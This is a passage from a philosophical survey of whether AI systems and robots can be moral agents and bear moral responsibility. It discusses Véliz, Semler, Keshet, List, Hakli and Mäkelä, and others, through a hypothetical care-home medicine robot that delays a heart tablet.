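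Véliz begins with autonomy, for which she takes eight meanings from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly. She considers two of them relevant to moral agency. One is self-governance, which includes reflecting on one's values and acting on them, and the other is responsiveness to reasons. She rejects the other six as tests of moral agency. For example, acting without outside help is not enough, because a tornado does that, and authenticity is not necessary, because someone who always imitates others is still a moral agent.

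Véliz argues that algorithms have neither. If a robot offers to carry someone's heavy shopping, the person's aching arms are not, in her view, a reason for the robot to help, because it has no desire to relieve them and no idea what the ache feels like. It is only carrying out an instruction. Algorithms that find customers for expensive, low-quality American colleges target people in poor areas who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. These algorithms cannot wonder whether this is wrong or look for more ethical work.

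These examples show that the algorithms cannot question their goals, but they don't show that a lack of feeling is the cause. The college algorithm cannot represent the question of whether its work is wrong, and making it feel pain would not change that. Véliz also wrote in 2021 that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons. People can now give a language model a reason in ordinary words and see its recommendation change. Whether the model responds to the reason *as* a reason is still open to dispute, but persuading and programming are no longer so clearly distinct.

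Véliz considers the objection that algorithms lack only the intelligence needed to be moral agents. She replies that a chess program morally opposed to playing chess could at least switch itself off in protest, and that intelligence does not determine an agent's goals. This is true, but an agent needs some intelligence to find a moral objection to its work, so the chess program's failure to protest is weak evidence about whether it is sentient.

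The zombie is a better test because it has no such limitations. By definition, it would give up a disreputable job whenever its human counterpart would. Véliz has to say that it still lacks motives of its own, because nothing moves it. If someone asks the zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts, it moves away, but it has never felt pain and so may not be responding to her reason. Feelings give people an "internal moral lab" in which they imagine what an action would do to others and are drawn towards it or away from it. Véliz follows David Hume in holding that beliefs alone cannot motivate anyone to act morally. She concludes that Moor's explicit and full ethical agents are really one kind, because no machine without sentience could identify ethical problems and respond adequately to them.

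She also shares Balogh's worry that people will shift responsibility for harm onto machines, but that worry is irrelevant to whether a zombie can act for moral reasons.

### Semler's agent without consciousness

Semler uses the same thought experiment to support the opposite conclusion. Her zombie has harmed someone, knows that this was wrong, can explain why, and offers compensation. She sees no reason to excuse it from responsibility merely because it does not feel its victim's pain. Since intuitions about zombies differ, she spends most of her argument asking whether the capacities that a moral agent needs each require consciousness.

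Semler sets a higher standard for moral agency than Floridi and Sanders do. Her moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons and be responsible for its actions. It also needs access consciousness, which means that its reasoning, memory and other systems can use the information it has. She denies that it needs phenomenal consciousness.

Semler first argues that actions need not be conscious. Experienced drivers, for example, often brake without being aware of it. An intentional action has the right causal connection with beliefs, desires and intentions, and she argues that these need not feel like anything either. A traveller packs her passport for Zurich partly because she believes that Switzerland is a country, but holding this belief does not feel like anything. A teacher may want a marker pen to write on the whiteboard without feeling any longing for it. Semler objects to theories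 that explain desire in terms of pleasure, because if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the pleasure must be distinct from the desire.

However, drivers, travellers and teachers are all conscious. A defender of the consciousness requirement could say that the traveller's belief counts as a belief only because she can bring it to mind, or that the teacher wants the pen only because she ultimately cares about something in a way she feels. Semler partly answers the point about caring by arguing that the teacher wants the pen because she wants to share her knowledge, and that this more basic desire need not involve a feeling either.

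A moral agent also needs moral concepts, which toddlers lack even though they can act. Having a concept requires more than producing the right word. It plausibly requires being able to combine the concept with others in new ways, so that anyone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary can also think that dogs are scary and cats are cute. A moral agent should also be able to distinguish moral rules from mere conventions. Semler argues that an agent without feelings could meet these requirements. Even the concept of pain has a third-personal side, which people use when thinking about someone else's pain. An agent that knew only this side would know that pain is bad, that people want to avoid it, and how it affects their behaviour.

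Semler thinks this is enough for the agent to know its obligations. Rodogno and Véliz would reject her premise that the missing part of the concept is optional. They could say that someone who has never felt pain doesn't understand what "pain is bad" means, just as they wouldn't understand a rule about an unknown substance.

Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities. Suppose a patient refuses a tablet because the last one made her dizzy. A responsive robot would notice that her dizziness is morally relevant, treat it as a reason against pressing her, and change its decision. It would also have decided differently if she had refused for another reason. None of this seems to require feelings, since a person can learn that someone is in pain by being told. Feelings often help people notice moral problems quickly, but they also mislead them. Semler cites Ronald Arkin's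 claim that unmanned weapons might behave more ethically than soldiers because they feel no fear or frustration.

Véliz would deny that the robot treats the dizziness as a reason. She holds that an agent responds to reasons only if it can feel moved by them, and that giving "dizziness" a high number on a list of priorities is no substitute. Semler answers that people sometimes follow their reasoning without feeling moved to, or while feeling moved to do otherwise, and we do not call them unresponsive to reasons. This seems right for individual decisions, but it doesn't show that someone who had never felt moved to do anything could come to treat something as a reason.

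The fourth capacity is moral understanding. Someone could follow a moral rulebook perfectly without understanding it. Semler borrows the philosopher Alison Hills's account, on which people who understand why something is wrong can follow an explanation of why it is wrong and explain it in their own words. They can also work out from the reasons that the act is wrong, identify the reasons when they know it is wrong, and do both in similar cases. A robot that understood why hiding tablets is wrong could therefore explain the problem to a new nurse and recognize it when someone proposed disguising an injection.

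One objection is that understanding requires empathy. Semler distinguishes cognitive empathy, which is representing what someone else feels, from affective empathy, which is sharing the feeling. Psychopaths tend to have the cognitive kind but little of the affective kind, and Véliz takes them as evidence that intelligence without moral emotion does not produce a moral agent. Semler replies that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly, or may fail to be moral agents because of other problems with governing themselves rationally. The evidence is therefore weak on both sides, particularly because psychopaths are conscious and feel many things.

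Semler also points out that people understand harms they have never experienced. Someone who has never been a refugee can understand why being one matters morally, and people can understand that an octopus's suffering matters although nobody knows what it is like. Véliz accepts that we need not have felt every kind of pain, but thinks we need some sense of pleasure and pain. Semler objects that ordinary sadness does not let anyone understand depression, so a little experience may contribute less than it seems to. But a person who has been sad at least knows that some states are bad to be in, and Véliz's minimum may provide that knowledge. Semler admits that her own claim is partly speculative, since no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness.

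Semler also considers whether moral motivation requires feelings. People often help others because it feels good or because they would feel guilty otherwise. She argues that if such feelings were necessary, all moral action would aim at the agent's own experiences, which most philosophers deny. Kantians, for instance, think that reason alone can lead people to do their duty. An unfeeling agent could desire that others do well, and it might have fewer selfish desires than humans because it would not enjoy satisfying them.

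This refutes the view that people act morally in order to feel good, but a Humean like Véliz need not hold that view. She can say that a nurse's goal is the patient's recovery, and that the nurse has this goal because of her compassion. Semler's unfeeling desire for the patient's recovery would then be only a tendency to bring it about, like a thermostat's tendency to bring a room to a set temperature. To answer this, Semler has to rely on her earlier claim that a desire is whatever plays the right part in producing action.

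Semler acknowledges that some theories of responsibility give emotions a central place, and that their supporters will not accept her conclusion. She sees her argument mainly as shifting the burden of proof to those who require consciousness, and it does show that they cannot take the requirement for granted. But showing that each capacity can sometimes operate without experience does not show that all of them could exist together in something that never has any, and neither side has an example that settles the question.

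Even if Semler is right, present machines may not qualify as moral agents. In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), she argues that existing AI systems lack mental states and therefore cannot act intentionally. She concludes this both on theories that explain mental states as internal representations and on theories that attribute them by interpreting behaviour. She and Johnson agree about today's computers, but Johnson thinks the obstacle is permanent.

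### What the problem of other minds proves

Floridi and Sanders point out that observers have no guaranteed access to anyone's mental states. Some functionalists conclude from this that moral agency consists of the observable features by which we recognize it, and that requiring consciousness is therefore superfluous. This conclusion doesn't follow, because doctors may diagnose a disease entirely from its symptoms even though the disease is more than those symptoms.

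Behdadi and Munthe discuss a proposal by Linda Johansson that accepts the problem of other minds but still allows that moral agency may require mental states, perhaps including consciousness. She proposes that people treat anything that shows the usual observable signs of these states as if it had them. We could then go on attributing agency as we do now without changing what the term means. (Mark Coeckelbergh gives appearances a moral importance of their own.) If Johansson's proposal is coherent, the problem of other minds cannot by itself support the functionalist definition.

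The usual signs of feeling may also be weaker evidence in machines. People infer that a nurse feels pain partly because she is human, as they are, and that reason doesn't apply to a robot.

A language model may describe pain fluently only because it learned from people's descriptions of it. Véliz concedes she cannot prove that algorithms lack sentience, but says she cannot prove that rocks lack it either. She puts the burden of proof on those who think algorithms can feel, and suggests that sentience may require a biological body.

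The difficulty also affects people who make consciousness a condition of moral agency, because they may be unable to tell whether a particular robot is conscious. This makes their requirement hard to apply, but it could still be correct, since moral agency could require consciousness even if we have no reliable test for it.

### Whether a language model chooses what it says

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, avoids much of the uncertainty about experience by looking at how language models produce their output. His argument has the following steps:

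1. Moral responsibility requires commitment-bearing agency, which means that an agent's actions express commitments it can answer for.
2. Such agency requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to regard actions as one's own.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models lack both intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to regard actions as their own.
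5. Language models are therefore not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

A state has intrinsic intentionality if it means something to the system that has it. When someone thinks "There is a dog in the yard", the thought is about a dog to that person, who is mistaken if no dog is there. A thermometer's reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but hasn't made a mistake. Keshet thinks a language model's output is like the thermometer's reading.

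A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling procedure picks one. Suppose a language model controls the medicine robot and has to complete the sentence "After this refusal I will", with probabilities of 0.6 for "wait", 0.3 for "call" and 0.1 for "ask". If the procedure always picks the most probable token, the robot waits every time. If it samples from the probabilities, the robot calls a nurse in about three out of ten identical cases.

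Engineers can adjust this variability with a setting called temperature, *T*. It raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and then rescales the results so they add to one. At a temperature of 0.5, the three probabilities become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01 before rescaling, and about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 afterwards. The robot now calls a nurse in only about one case out of five, although nothing about the patient has changed and the robot has not reconsidered anything.

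Keshet is right that the variation from random sampling is no more a choice than the robot PERI dropping the globe at random would be. But this shows less than his title suggests, because engineers can turn sampling off and always take the most probable token. The important question is whether calculating the probabilities involves anything like weighing reasons, and randomness at the final step cannot settle that.

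Keshet thinks language models learn statistical patterns in language without grasping meanings. He draws on John Searle's argument that manipulating symbols according to rules is not enough for understanding, and on Stevan Harnad's question of how symbols could acquire meaning if they are connected only to other symbols. He holds the same view of models that also process images or sound, since studies find that they often neglect these inputs and rely on text. So-called reasoning models produce intermediate steps and may compare several answers, but they choose among them by likelihood, consistency or an external score.

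Functionalists reply that a state is a belief or an intention because of its causes and effects, whatever the system is made of. A brain also consists of parts that understand nothing, and one could describe how its cells fire without mentioning reasons. Likewise, describing a model as a calculator of token probabilities does not show that it has no beliefs. Keshet answers that behaving like a person does not make a model's states meaningful to it or its outputs its own. This is a good answer to someone who looks only at inputs and outputs, but functionalists usually care about the organization in between, and Keshet needs to say more about what that organization would still lack.

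Keshet's account of training is also incomplete. He says that sampling plays no part in it, which is true when a model learns to predict the next token in human text. But developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model samples its own answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward, so the model's behaviour has consequences that shape its later behaviour. Keshet could still reply that the rewards come from outside the model. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, similarly compare AI systems to people raised under severe oppression, whose values others have imposed on them, but say that the systems, unlike these people, cannot critically revise their values.

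Keshet's remarks on commitment are more persuasive. A model may argue in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, without treating either answer as binding. A medicine robot that promised to return in ten minutes and then acted as if it had said nothing would not have made a real promise. But engineers could try to correct this fault. If a robot remembered its promises, planned around them, and acknowledged when it had broken one, a functionalist could reasonably say that it had commitments. Keshet would then have to argue that they meant nothing to the robot, and the question would again be whether the right organization is enough for something to mean anything to a system.

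### Duties without the possibility of being wronged

Philosophers have usually assumed that every moral agent is also a moral patient. Formosa and colleagues quote Himma's view that moral agents are "usually, if not always" moral patients. Floridi and Sanders go further and call an agent that is not a patient "utterly unrealistic", because it would have to affect the world without the world being able to affect it. But something can be affected without being wronged, as when someone damages a robot with a hammer and wrongs only its owner.

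Formosa and colleagues suggest that an artificial agent could have duties even if nobody could wrong it. They propose that a moral patient, someone who can be wronged, must be able to experience its interests being promoted or frustrated, though the experience need not be pleasant or unpleasant. They imagine a Vulcan, like the unemotional characters in *Star Trek*, who consciously registers that something has gone against his interests but does not suffer. A machine with no experience at all would not be a moral patient under this proposal, but it might be a moral agent of a limited kind if it could weigh ethical considerations in a wide range of new situations. Formosa and colleagues present this as a possibility worth exploring and do not claim to have shown that moral agency is possible without consciousness.

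A medicine robot of this sort could have a duty to keep a patient's medical details private, and would act wrongly by revealing them to a visitor. The staff would owe the robot nothing. They could switch it off mid-conversation, and if this wronged anyone, it would be the patient. In her thesis, Semler distinguishes agents whose acts can be wrong from agents who can also be responsible, so the robot might have duties even if nobody could fairly blame it for neglecting them. She also argues that unconscious agents would be unsuited to some roles in the moral community.

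This combination is harder to defend than it looks. Semler needs the robot's desires to be real even though it feels nothing, because otherwise it could not act for reasons. But if they are real, someone could ask why frustrating them is not bad for the robot. Formosa and colleagues answer that frustration matters morally only when someone experiences it. Critics of the view that moral patients must be conscious reply that some things may be good or bad for a being without affecting its experiences. If they are right, a robot with desires of its own might be a moral patient, and the features that gave it duties to the patient might also give the staff duties to it.

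## Whether a robot can be responsible for what it does

If a robot with duties neglected one of them, people would want to know whom to blame. An agent is responsible for a harm if it is a fitting target of blame for it. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, trace two of the usual conditions back to Aristotle, namely that agents control their actions and know what they are doing. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, adds that they must be able to judge their choices as right or wrong and respond appropriately to those judgements. Many philosophers also require an agent's motives to be its own, which would excuse someone who acted under hypnosis.

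### One missed dose and four candidates for blame

Suppose a patient refuses a heart tablet at eight in the morning. The medicine robot has learned that she often changes her mind if it leaves her alone, so it waits three hours before asking again. She collapses at ten. A nurse who knew about the refusal would have come at once.

The robot had control in the sense that matters to engineers, because nobody was steering it and it was able to call a nurse. Whether it had the necessary knowledge depends on its data. If its makers never recorded that this medicine cannot wait, the robot was like a nurse with a misprinted chart. If they did record it, the robot had the information but may still have been unable to judge that waiting was wrong. Its motives are the hardest to assess, because its makers chose its goals.

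The designer didn't choose the three-hour pause and perhaps could not have predicted it. But she knew that the robot could lengthen its pauses, and she could have set a maximum. The nurse on duty could have gone to the patient's room, but she was relying on the robot to report problems and it had reported none. She would be more to blame if she had seen the refusal in the robot's log and ignored it. The care home chose to buy the robot and let the staff rely on it, and could have insisted that a nurse hear about every refused heart tablet.

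List thinks people are responsible for what a machine does only to the extent that they had a part in operating, authorizing or designing it. These roles fit the nurse, the care home and the designer, but they are not necessarily to blame, because all three may have taken reasonable care.

### The argument from design

Johnson has a second reason for denying that computers are moral agents, besides their lack of mental states. She accepts that artefacts have a kind of intentionality, but says that their designers put it there. In her view, future computers will still be products of human decisions and institutions, however independently they behave. Behdadi and Munthe call this the independence argument, according to which something designed by a moral agent cannot be a moral agent itself, even if it qualifies in every other way.

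On this argument, the robot's three-hour wait belongs to the people who gave it the goal of getting patients to take their medicine. But where a purpose came from doesn't determine whose it is now. A nurse may care about her patients only because a teacher persuaded her to, but the concern is still hers. Johnson needs to explain why a purpose that comes from a programmer is different.

The argument looks weaker for machines that rewrite their own rules. In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf imagine a table that controls a program's behaviour. If the program cannot modify the table, they hold the designer fully responsible for what it does. They then imagine a program that can modify the whole table and meets Floridi and Sanders's conditions for moral agency. In a passage that Behdadi and Munthe quote, they accept that the designer's original intentions might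 no longer be discernible at any level of abstraction. They still hold the designer strongly responsible, because the limits she set on the program greatly affect how it changes.

The medicine robot's table might list how long to wait after each kind of refusal. After a year of learning, the robot may have replaced all the original numbers. But the designer chose to let the numbers change without limit, and chose what the robot would treat as success.

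The fact that a robot was designed is a good reason to hold its designer responsible, but it doesn't show that the robot isn't responsible too. More than one party can be fully to blame for the same outcome. If two nurses hear an alarm and both ignore it, each may be fully to blame for what happens. To show that the robot isn't responsible, one needs a further argument that being designed makes it unfit for blame.

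### Programming as manipulation

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), Hakli and Mäkelä observe that critics of robot responsibility usually pick a capacity that robots lack, such as emotion, and claim that responsibility requires it. Roboticists can always reply that they will build that capacity into the next generation of robots. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore grant for the sake of argument that engineers could build a robot with consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its values. They argue that such a robot might still not be responsible, because of how it got these capacities.

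They rely on an example by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann works on philosophy twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but, after years of reflection, values many other things more than philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When persuasion fails, he hires brainwashers, who instill Ann's values in Beth and remove any competing ones. Beth now loves her work and, when she reflects on her new life, approves of it. Mele judges that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. "Autonomous" here means self-governing, which is more than operating without a human controller. Since the two women are now psychologically alike in the relevant ways, the difference must lie in their pasts.

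A robot never had earlier values for its makers to remove, but Mele thinks an agent's values can be compelled without any such removal. He imagines a devil who creates an agent with values already in place. The agent's psychology prevents it from shedding these values, and it did not arrange to have them. Mele calls such values compelled, and Hakli and Mäkelä say the same of a robot's programmed goals.

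They argue that learning doesn't solve the problem. A robot with no goals would do nothing, and would not even learn. In reinforcement learning, engineers decide what earns a reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the medicine robot earns 1 point when a patient takes a dose, but loses 0.1 for each repeat request and 0.2 for each call to a nurse. In its experience, waiting and asking once more works nine times out of ten, while calling a nurse works nineteen times out of twenty. Waiting earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points on average, and calling earns 0.95 − 0.2 = 0.75, so the robot waits. More experience may change its estimate of what works, but not the points. Because the engineers gave a heart tablet and a vitamin pill the same score, the robot will treat them the same way.

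Hakli and Mäkelä contrast this with a man whose tyrannical father, a soldier, brings him up to share his values. The son becomes a mercenary. After a few years of killing, he begins to question what he is doing, goes through a crisis, and becomes a peace activist. They doubt that anyone could even imagine a robot in his place.

This argument is in tension with what Hakli and Mäkelä granted at the start, that the robot can reflect on its values and adopt those it thinks have the best reasons behind them. A robot with this ability could apparently give up its programmed values, just as the mercenary gave up his father's. They could answer that the robot's reflection would itself depend on programmed values and would tend to endorse them, as Beth's reflection endorses her new life. But the mercenary must also have judged his life by values he already had, and some of those presumably came from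 his upbringing or his genes.

### Whether upbringing is any different

Sullins's reply to Bringsjord seems to apply here too. If outside influences on a robot's character excuse it, similar influences would excuse everyone. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that they object only to certain kinds of outside causes. In their view, an agent can be autonomous if its choices come from goals and values that are authentically its own.

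Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, thinks this reply does not address the challenge, which is to explain why a person's values are authentic and a designed robot's are not. Many compatibilists think there is no such difference. Harry Frankfurt, for example, holds that what we are matters, not how we came to be that way. On his view, a manipulator could create a morally free agent, and Beth is as responsible as Ann.

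Other compatibilists excuse Beth but not designed agents, because brainwashing overrides values that a person already has, and a designed agent starts with none to override. Mele has recommended this position to compatibilists, which is awkward for Hakli and Mäkelä, who take their account of autonomy from his earlier work. In another of his examples, a goddess called Diana assembles a zygote so that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will do a particular thing thirty years later. Mele wrote that compatibilists should regard Ernie as free and responsible if he has the right capacities.

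Gudmunsen wants to excuse both Beth and Ernie, so he has to explain how they differ from people with an ordinary upbringing. He starts with an account by Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias, in which the causal source of an action is the cause with the strongest and most reliable connection to it across different circumstances. When someone decides to go home, her decision is usually the source of her going, because she would have stayed if she had decided to stay. The source of a manipulated person's action is the manipulator's intention.

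Hannah Tierney and David Glick object that an outside source does not always excuse the agent. If a distracted driver hits a pothole and crashes, the pothole might be the source of the crash, but the driver is still to blame. Gudmunsen responds by limiting his condition to other agents, so that someone is not autonomous, and cannot be responsible for an action, if the action's causal source is something another agent did.

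Most people pass this test for most of what they do. Their parents may be the source of some habits and tastes, but inherited dispositions and evolved drives limit how far anyone can shape a child, and choosing to have a child doesn't determine the child's genes. Someone indoctrinated by a cult from birth might fail the test, which seems reasonable. Today's robots also fail, because their designers are the source of most of what they do. The medicine robot would have behaved differently if its designers had wanted a different kind of robot, and it has no evolved drives to limit their influence.

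Gudmunsen leaves open the possibility that a designed agent could be responsible. Engineers could set up an artificial environment in which agents evolve, so that evolutionary forces, rather than the designers, become the source of their behaviour. Ordinary machine learning with evolutionary methods would probably not be enough, since the designers still influence the outcome too much. He also considers choosing a robot's desires at random. But if the designers write the list of desires, they may still be the source of its behaviour, and if the desires themselves are random, the result may not be a coherent agent.

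Gudmunsen's condition has a strange consequence, which Mele anticipated. Suppose Beth's values change because she passes through an electrical field. She has no more control over the change than if someone had brainwashed her. Gudmunsen accepts that she remains autonomous in this case, whereas Hakli and Mäkelä follow Mele in holding that the source of compulsion need not be an agent. Likewise, if engineers wrote one medicine robot's program and an identical program evolved in another, Gudmunsen's condition would allow only the second robot to be responsible for waiting three hours. It is hard to see why the patient's family should blame one and excuse the other when both can understand and do exactly the same things.

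It seems more plausible that responsibility depends mainly on whether an agent can now question its values and change them for good reasons. A robot's history would then matter as evidence of whether it can do this, since makers usually build robots to keep the goals they were given. This view has its own difficulty with Beth, who can question her values but will always approve of them. But it explains why the medicine robot isn't responsible for the missed dose. The robot cannot ask whether a heart tablet should count for more than a vitamin pill, and that would still be true if its program had evolved.

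Gudmunsen (2025), in *Designing responsible agents*, goes further than his earlier work by arguing that designed agents can be responsible under all mainstream theories of responsibility. The theories differ in how hard such agents would be to make. Frankfurt's theory would require engineers to build the right capacities, while a theory like Gudmunsen's own would also require them to give up much of their influence over how the agent turned out.

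### When nobody seems to be to blame

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that when a robot isn't responsible for what it does, sometimes no person is either. In a passage that List quotes, he says that manufacturers and operators of learning machines cannot in principle predict what the machines will do, and so cannot be held responsible for it. He says society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a "responsibility gap". Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) add that sharing the blame may not help, because if no individual had enough knowledge and control, there may be no group whose members had enough between them.

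List adopts Johannes Himmelreich's more precise definition, in which a responsibility gap occurs if something that is only a minimal agent performs an act, nobody else is fully responsible for it, and a normal human who did the same would have been responsible. The missed dose might fit this definition, since a human nurse who knew about the refusal and waited three hours would be to blame.

However, List doubts that unpredictability alone excuses anyone, and the example supports him. The designer only needed to foresee that a robot free to lengthen its pauses might one day make one too long, not that it would pause for three hours at eight o'clock on a particular morning. People are often to blame for harms they could foresee only in general terms, such as harm to a patient they left alone with a new trainee.

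A responsibility gap is more likely if everyone took reasonable care. The designer may have capped the pauses and tested the robot for a year, but an unforeseeable combination of faults may still have defeated the cap. One could treat the harm like a natural disaster, for which nobody is to blame. List sees a difference, because natural disasters don't normally result from anyone's intentional actions, whereas an autonomous robot pursues goals. But animals pursue goals too, and Himmelreich acknowledges that his definition also covers their actions. If a well-trained guide dog suddenly leads its owner into the road, people may conclude that it was a terrible accident without feeling that someone should be to blame.

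People can also easily mistake a company's evasion of responsibility for a responsibility gap. Nyholm et al. describe a care robot meant to advise an elderly woman on what to wear in different weather. It gives her bad advice and she falls ill. When her family complain, the company refers them to small print saying that customers use the robot at their own risk. The small print might protect the company from a lawsuit, but if the company tested the robot badly, it is still just as much to blame.

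People can also accept responsibility in advance. List suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems, or their legal representatives, are fit to be held responsible. Where they are not, he proposes strict liability as one option, meaning that the owner or operator would pay for any harm even if nobody had been negligent. This would encourage owners and operators to choose safe machines and buy insurance. The care home would compensate the patient without a long argument about who could have predicted the pause.

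This settles who pays for a harm, but agreeing to pay doesn't make someone guilty of it. *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (2025) has a similar ambiguity between having a role and deserving blame, because it treats moral responsibility as a role that human and artificial agents can share within a larger system. The medicine robot has a role, and its failure to fill it well caused harm. That isn't enough to make the robot blameworthy, since a smoke alarm can also fail in its role and nobody thinks it deserves blame.

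### Punishing a machine

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow argues that using certain autonomous weapons would be unfair either to the people they might kill or to an officer who takes the blame for something she couldn't control. He says that the more autonomous these weapons become, the less fair it is to blame their designers or the officers who order their use, and that the weapons themselves cannot be responsible because nobody can punish them. As Hakli and Mäkelä summarize his reasoning, holding someone responsible requires that reward and punishment be at least conceptually possible, and robots cannot suffer.

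The care home could switch off the medicine robot or retrain it. Floridi and Sanders would regard this as a response to the robot's accountability, but it would be a punishment only if it was bad for the robot. The claim that responsibility requires the possibility of punishment is consistent with holding a murderer responsible even if he dies before his trial. Punishing him was possible in principle, whereas a machine without feelings could never suffer.

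A better objection is that blame involves more than punishment. The patient's family may want someone to admit the mistake, explain it, apologize and make sure it doesn't happen again. It isn't obvious that all of this requires suffering, and Semler's unfeeling zombie could do much of it. Sparrow's argument is therefore strongest for people who think wrongdoers deserve to suffer. For them, a robot's ability to feel pain would remove one obstacle to blaming it, though making punishment possible would be a very bad reason to build a robot that feels pain.

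In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher argues that when an agent causes harm, people look for someone who deserves to be punished for it. As robots cause more harm, people will look for culprits more often, but neither the robots nor their makers will usually deserve punishment. Danaher calls this a retribution gap. Compensation does not close it, since a victim's family may accept a payment and still feel that someone should be punished.

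Danaher warns that people may punish a scapegoat, or may lose confidence in the law if it punishes nobody. He also sees an opportunity for those who want people to care less about retribution. His argument combines a prediction about what people will want with a claim about what is fair, and the prediction depends on whom people actually blame when robots do harm.

Taking responsibility in advance helps less with punishment than with compensation. The care home's manager could promise to answer personally for whatever the robot does. If she then did everything anyone could reasonably ask, punishing her for the missed dose would make her the kind of scapegoat Danaher worries about. But she could still owe the family an explanation and an apology.

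### Agents under supervision

Matthias and Sparrow mostly consider machines that people cannot control, but many robots work for someone who sets their goals and can stop them. *Instrumental Robots* (Köhler 2020) discusses Sven Nyholm's suggestion that current AI systems probably have "supervised agency", meaning that they can pursue goals and follow rules within a limited area while a person watches over them. Nyholm therefore thinks it is a mistake to ask who would be responsible if the machine were acting alone. In his view, the person and the machine act together, with the person as senior partner, so responsibility belongs mainly with those who supervise the machine and can change how it works.

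Köhler agrees that the machines act under supervision, but he thinks people use them as instruments rather than acting together with them, even though the machines are agents. On a ward, a doctor uses a pump but works with a junior colleague, who can share the aim of helping the patient and object to the doctor's plan. Unless the medicine robot can do something similar, Köhler's description seems to fit it better. The choice between the two accounts makes little difference to the nurse, because on both of them the robot's agency doesn't relieve her of responsibility.

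Some philosophers think the robot can share the blame as part of a hybrid agent made up of people and machines, because machines influence what people do. The nurse stayed away from the patient partly because the robot hadn't called. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) answer that if robots cannot be moral agents, they cannot be partly responsible either. This seems right, since a broken call button would also have kept the nurse away, and we would not hold the button responsible.

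Supervision also has to be possible in practice. The nurse has the knowledge and control that responsibility requires if she sees every refusal on a screen and can cancel the robot's pause. If she is looking after forty patients and the robot reports only what it classifies as urgent, she is a supervisor in name only. Blaming her would then be as unfair as blaming Sparrow's officer, and it would be better to ask why the care home arranged the work this way.

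### The comparison with corporations

People regularly blame organizations, such as care homes, even though organizations aren't people. List thinks this blame is often justified, and that this makes it easier to understand how a robot could be responsible. Suitably organized groups have their own goals and beliefs and act on them. Economists, for instance, explain a firm's behaviour by its aim of making a profit.

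List describes the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a passenger ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found terrible safety procedures and sloppiness at every level of the company. Yet because the disaster resulted from many small failures, the courts did not find any individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match it. If the company itself was responsible, there was no gap in responsibility.

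List does not infer that something is responsible merely because blaming it would close a gap. A hurricane isn't to blame for the damage it causes just because nobody else is. A company can be responsible because it can meet the conditions of knowledge, control and moral judgement. For example, it may have an ethics committee, and it can change its policies in response to criticism. Philip Pettit calls agents of this kind "conversable", meaning that others can give them reasons and ask for reasons in return. List sees no obstacle in principle to a conversable robot, but he says moral agency is difficult to implement in machines and does not claim that truly conversable machines already exist.

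He considers the objection that a robot's responsibility must really belong to its makers, and answers by comparing them to parents. Parents play a large part in making their children who they are, but they are not normally responsible for what the children do as adults. He even thinks robots can be more independent than companies, because a company can act only through its members, while a robot can keep working after its designers have left.

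Hakli and Mäkelä draw the opposite conclusion from the same comparison. They think it is unfair to hold a group responsible in its own right, because its members give it its purpose and control everything it does. They acknowledge that this argument does not fully apply to robots, which can act without continuous human control, so they also need to argue that programming resembles manipulation.

Another weakness of the comparison is that a company may be able to respond to moral criticism only because its members can. List replies that it doesn't matter how the ability comes about, as long as the company has it. This is a fair defence of corporate responsibility, but it gives little reason to expect the same ability in a robot, which has no members to supply it. A robot with a language model can produce reasons when asked, but to be fully conversable it would also have to act on good criticism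 afterwards. If the patient's daughter explains why a heart tablet cannot wait, and the robot agrees but waits three hours again the next morning, it has not taken in the reason.

Companies also own property, so courts can fine them. In 2017 a European Parliament report recommended exploring a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would make the robots responsible for repairing the damage they cause. Someone would have to give the robot money or insurance, as List recognizes. Otherwise, the care home could tell the patient's family to seek compensation from a robot that owned nothing. List says no one should be able to escape the consequences of a harmful act because "the algorithm did it".

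On List's conditions, the care home is a much better candidate for blame than its robot. The home could have found out how often patients refused their medicine and how long the robot waited, and it had the power to change the rules. It can also understand a complaint, admit that it relied too heavily on the robot, and have nurses deal with refused heart tablets in future.

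## Moral agency as a status that people grant in practice

People already treat some machines rather like moral agents, and psychologists have developed ways to measure how far they do so. After a missed dose, for example, the patient's daughter may shout at the robot, and a nurse may tell a colleague that it "forgot", even if the care home deserves the blame. Several philosophers start by asking how people treat robots, or how they ought to, and leave open what the robots are like on the inside.

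### Robots that appear to care

People expect a colleague to keep a promise without first checking whether she has a mind. Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, argues that even courts cannot check this. Judges reconstruct the crime, observe the defendant and imagine what he was thinking, but they never see his free will. Coeckelbergh uses the terms "virtual agency" and "virtual responsibility" for the agency and responsibility that people ascribe to each other on the basis of appearance. He thinks people would be justified in ascribing virtual responsibility to a robot too if it appeared to have the capacities of a human moral agent.

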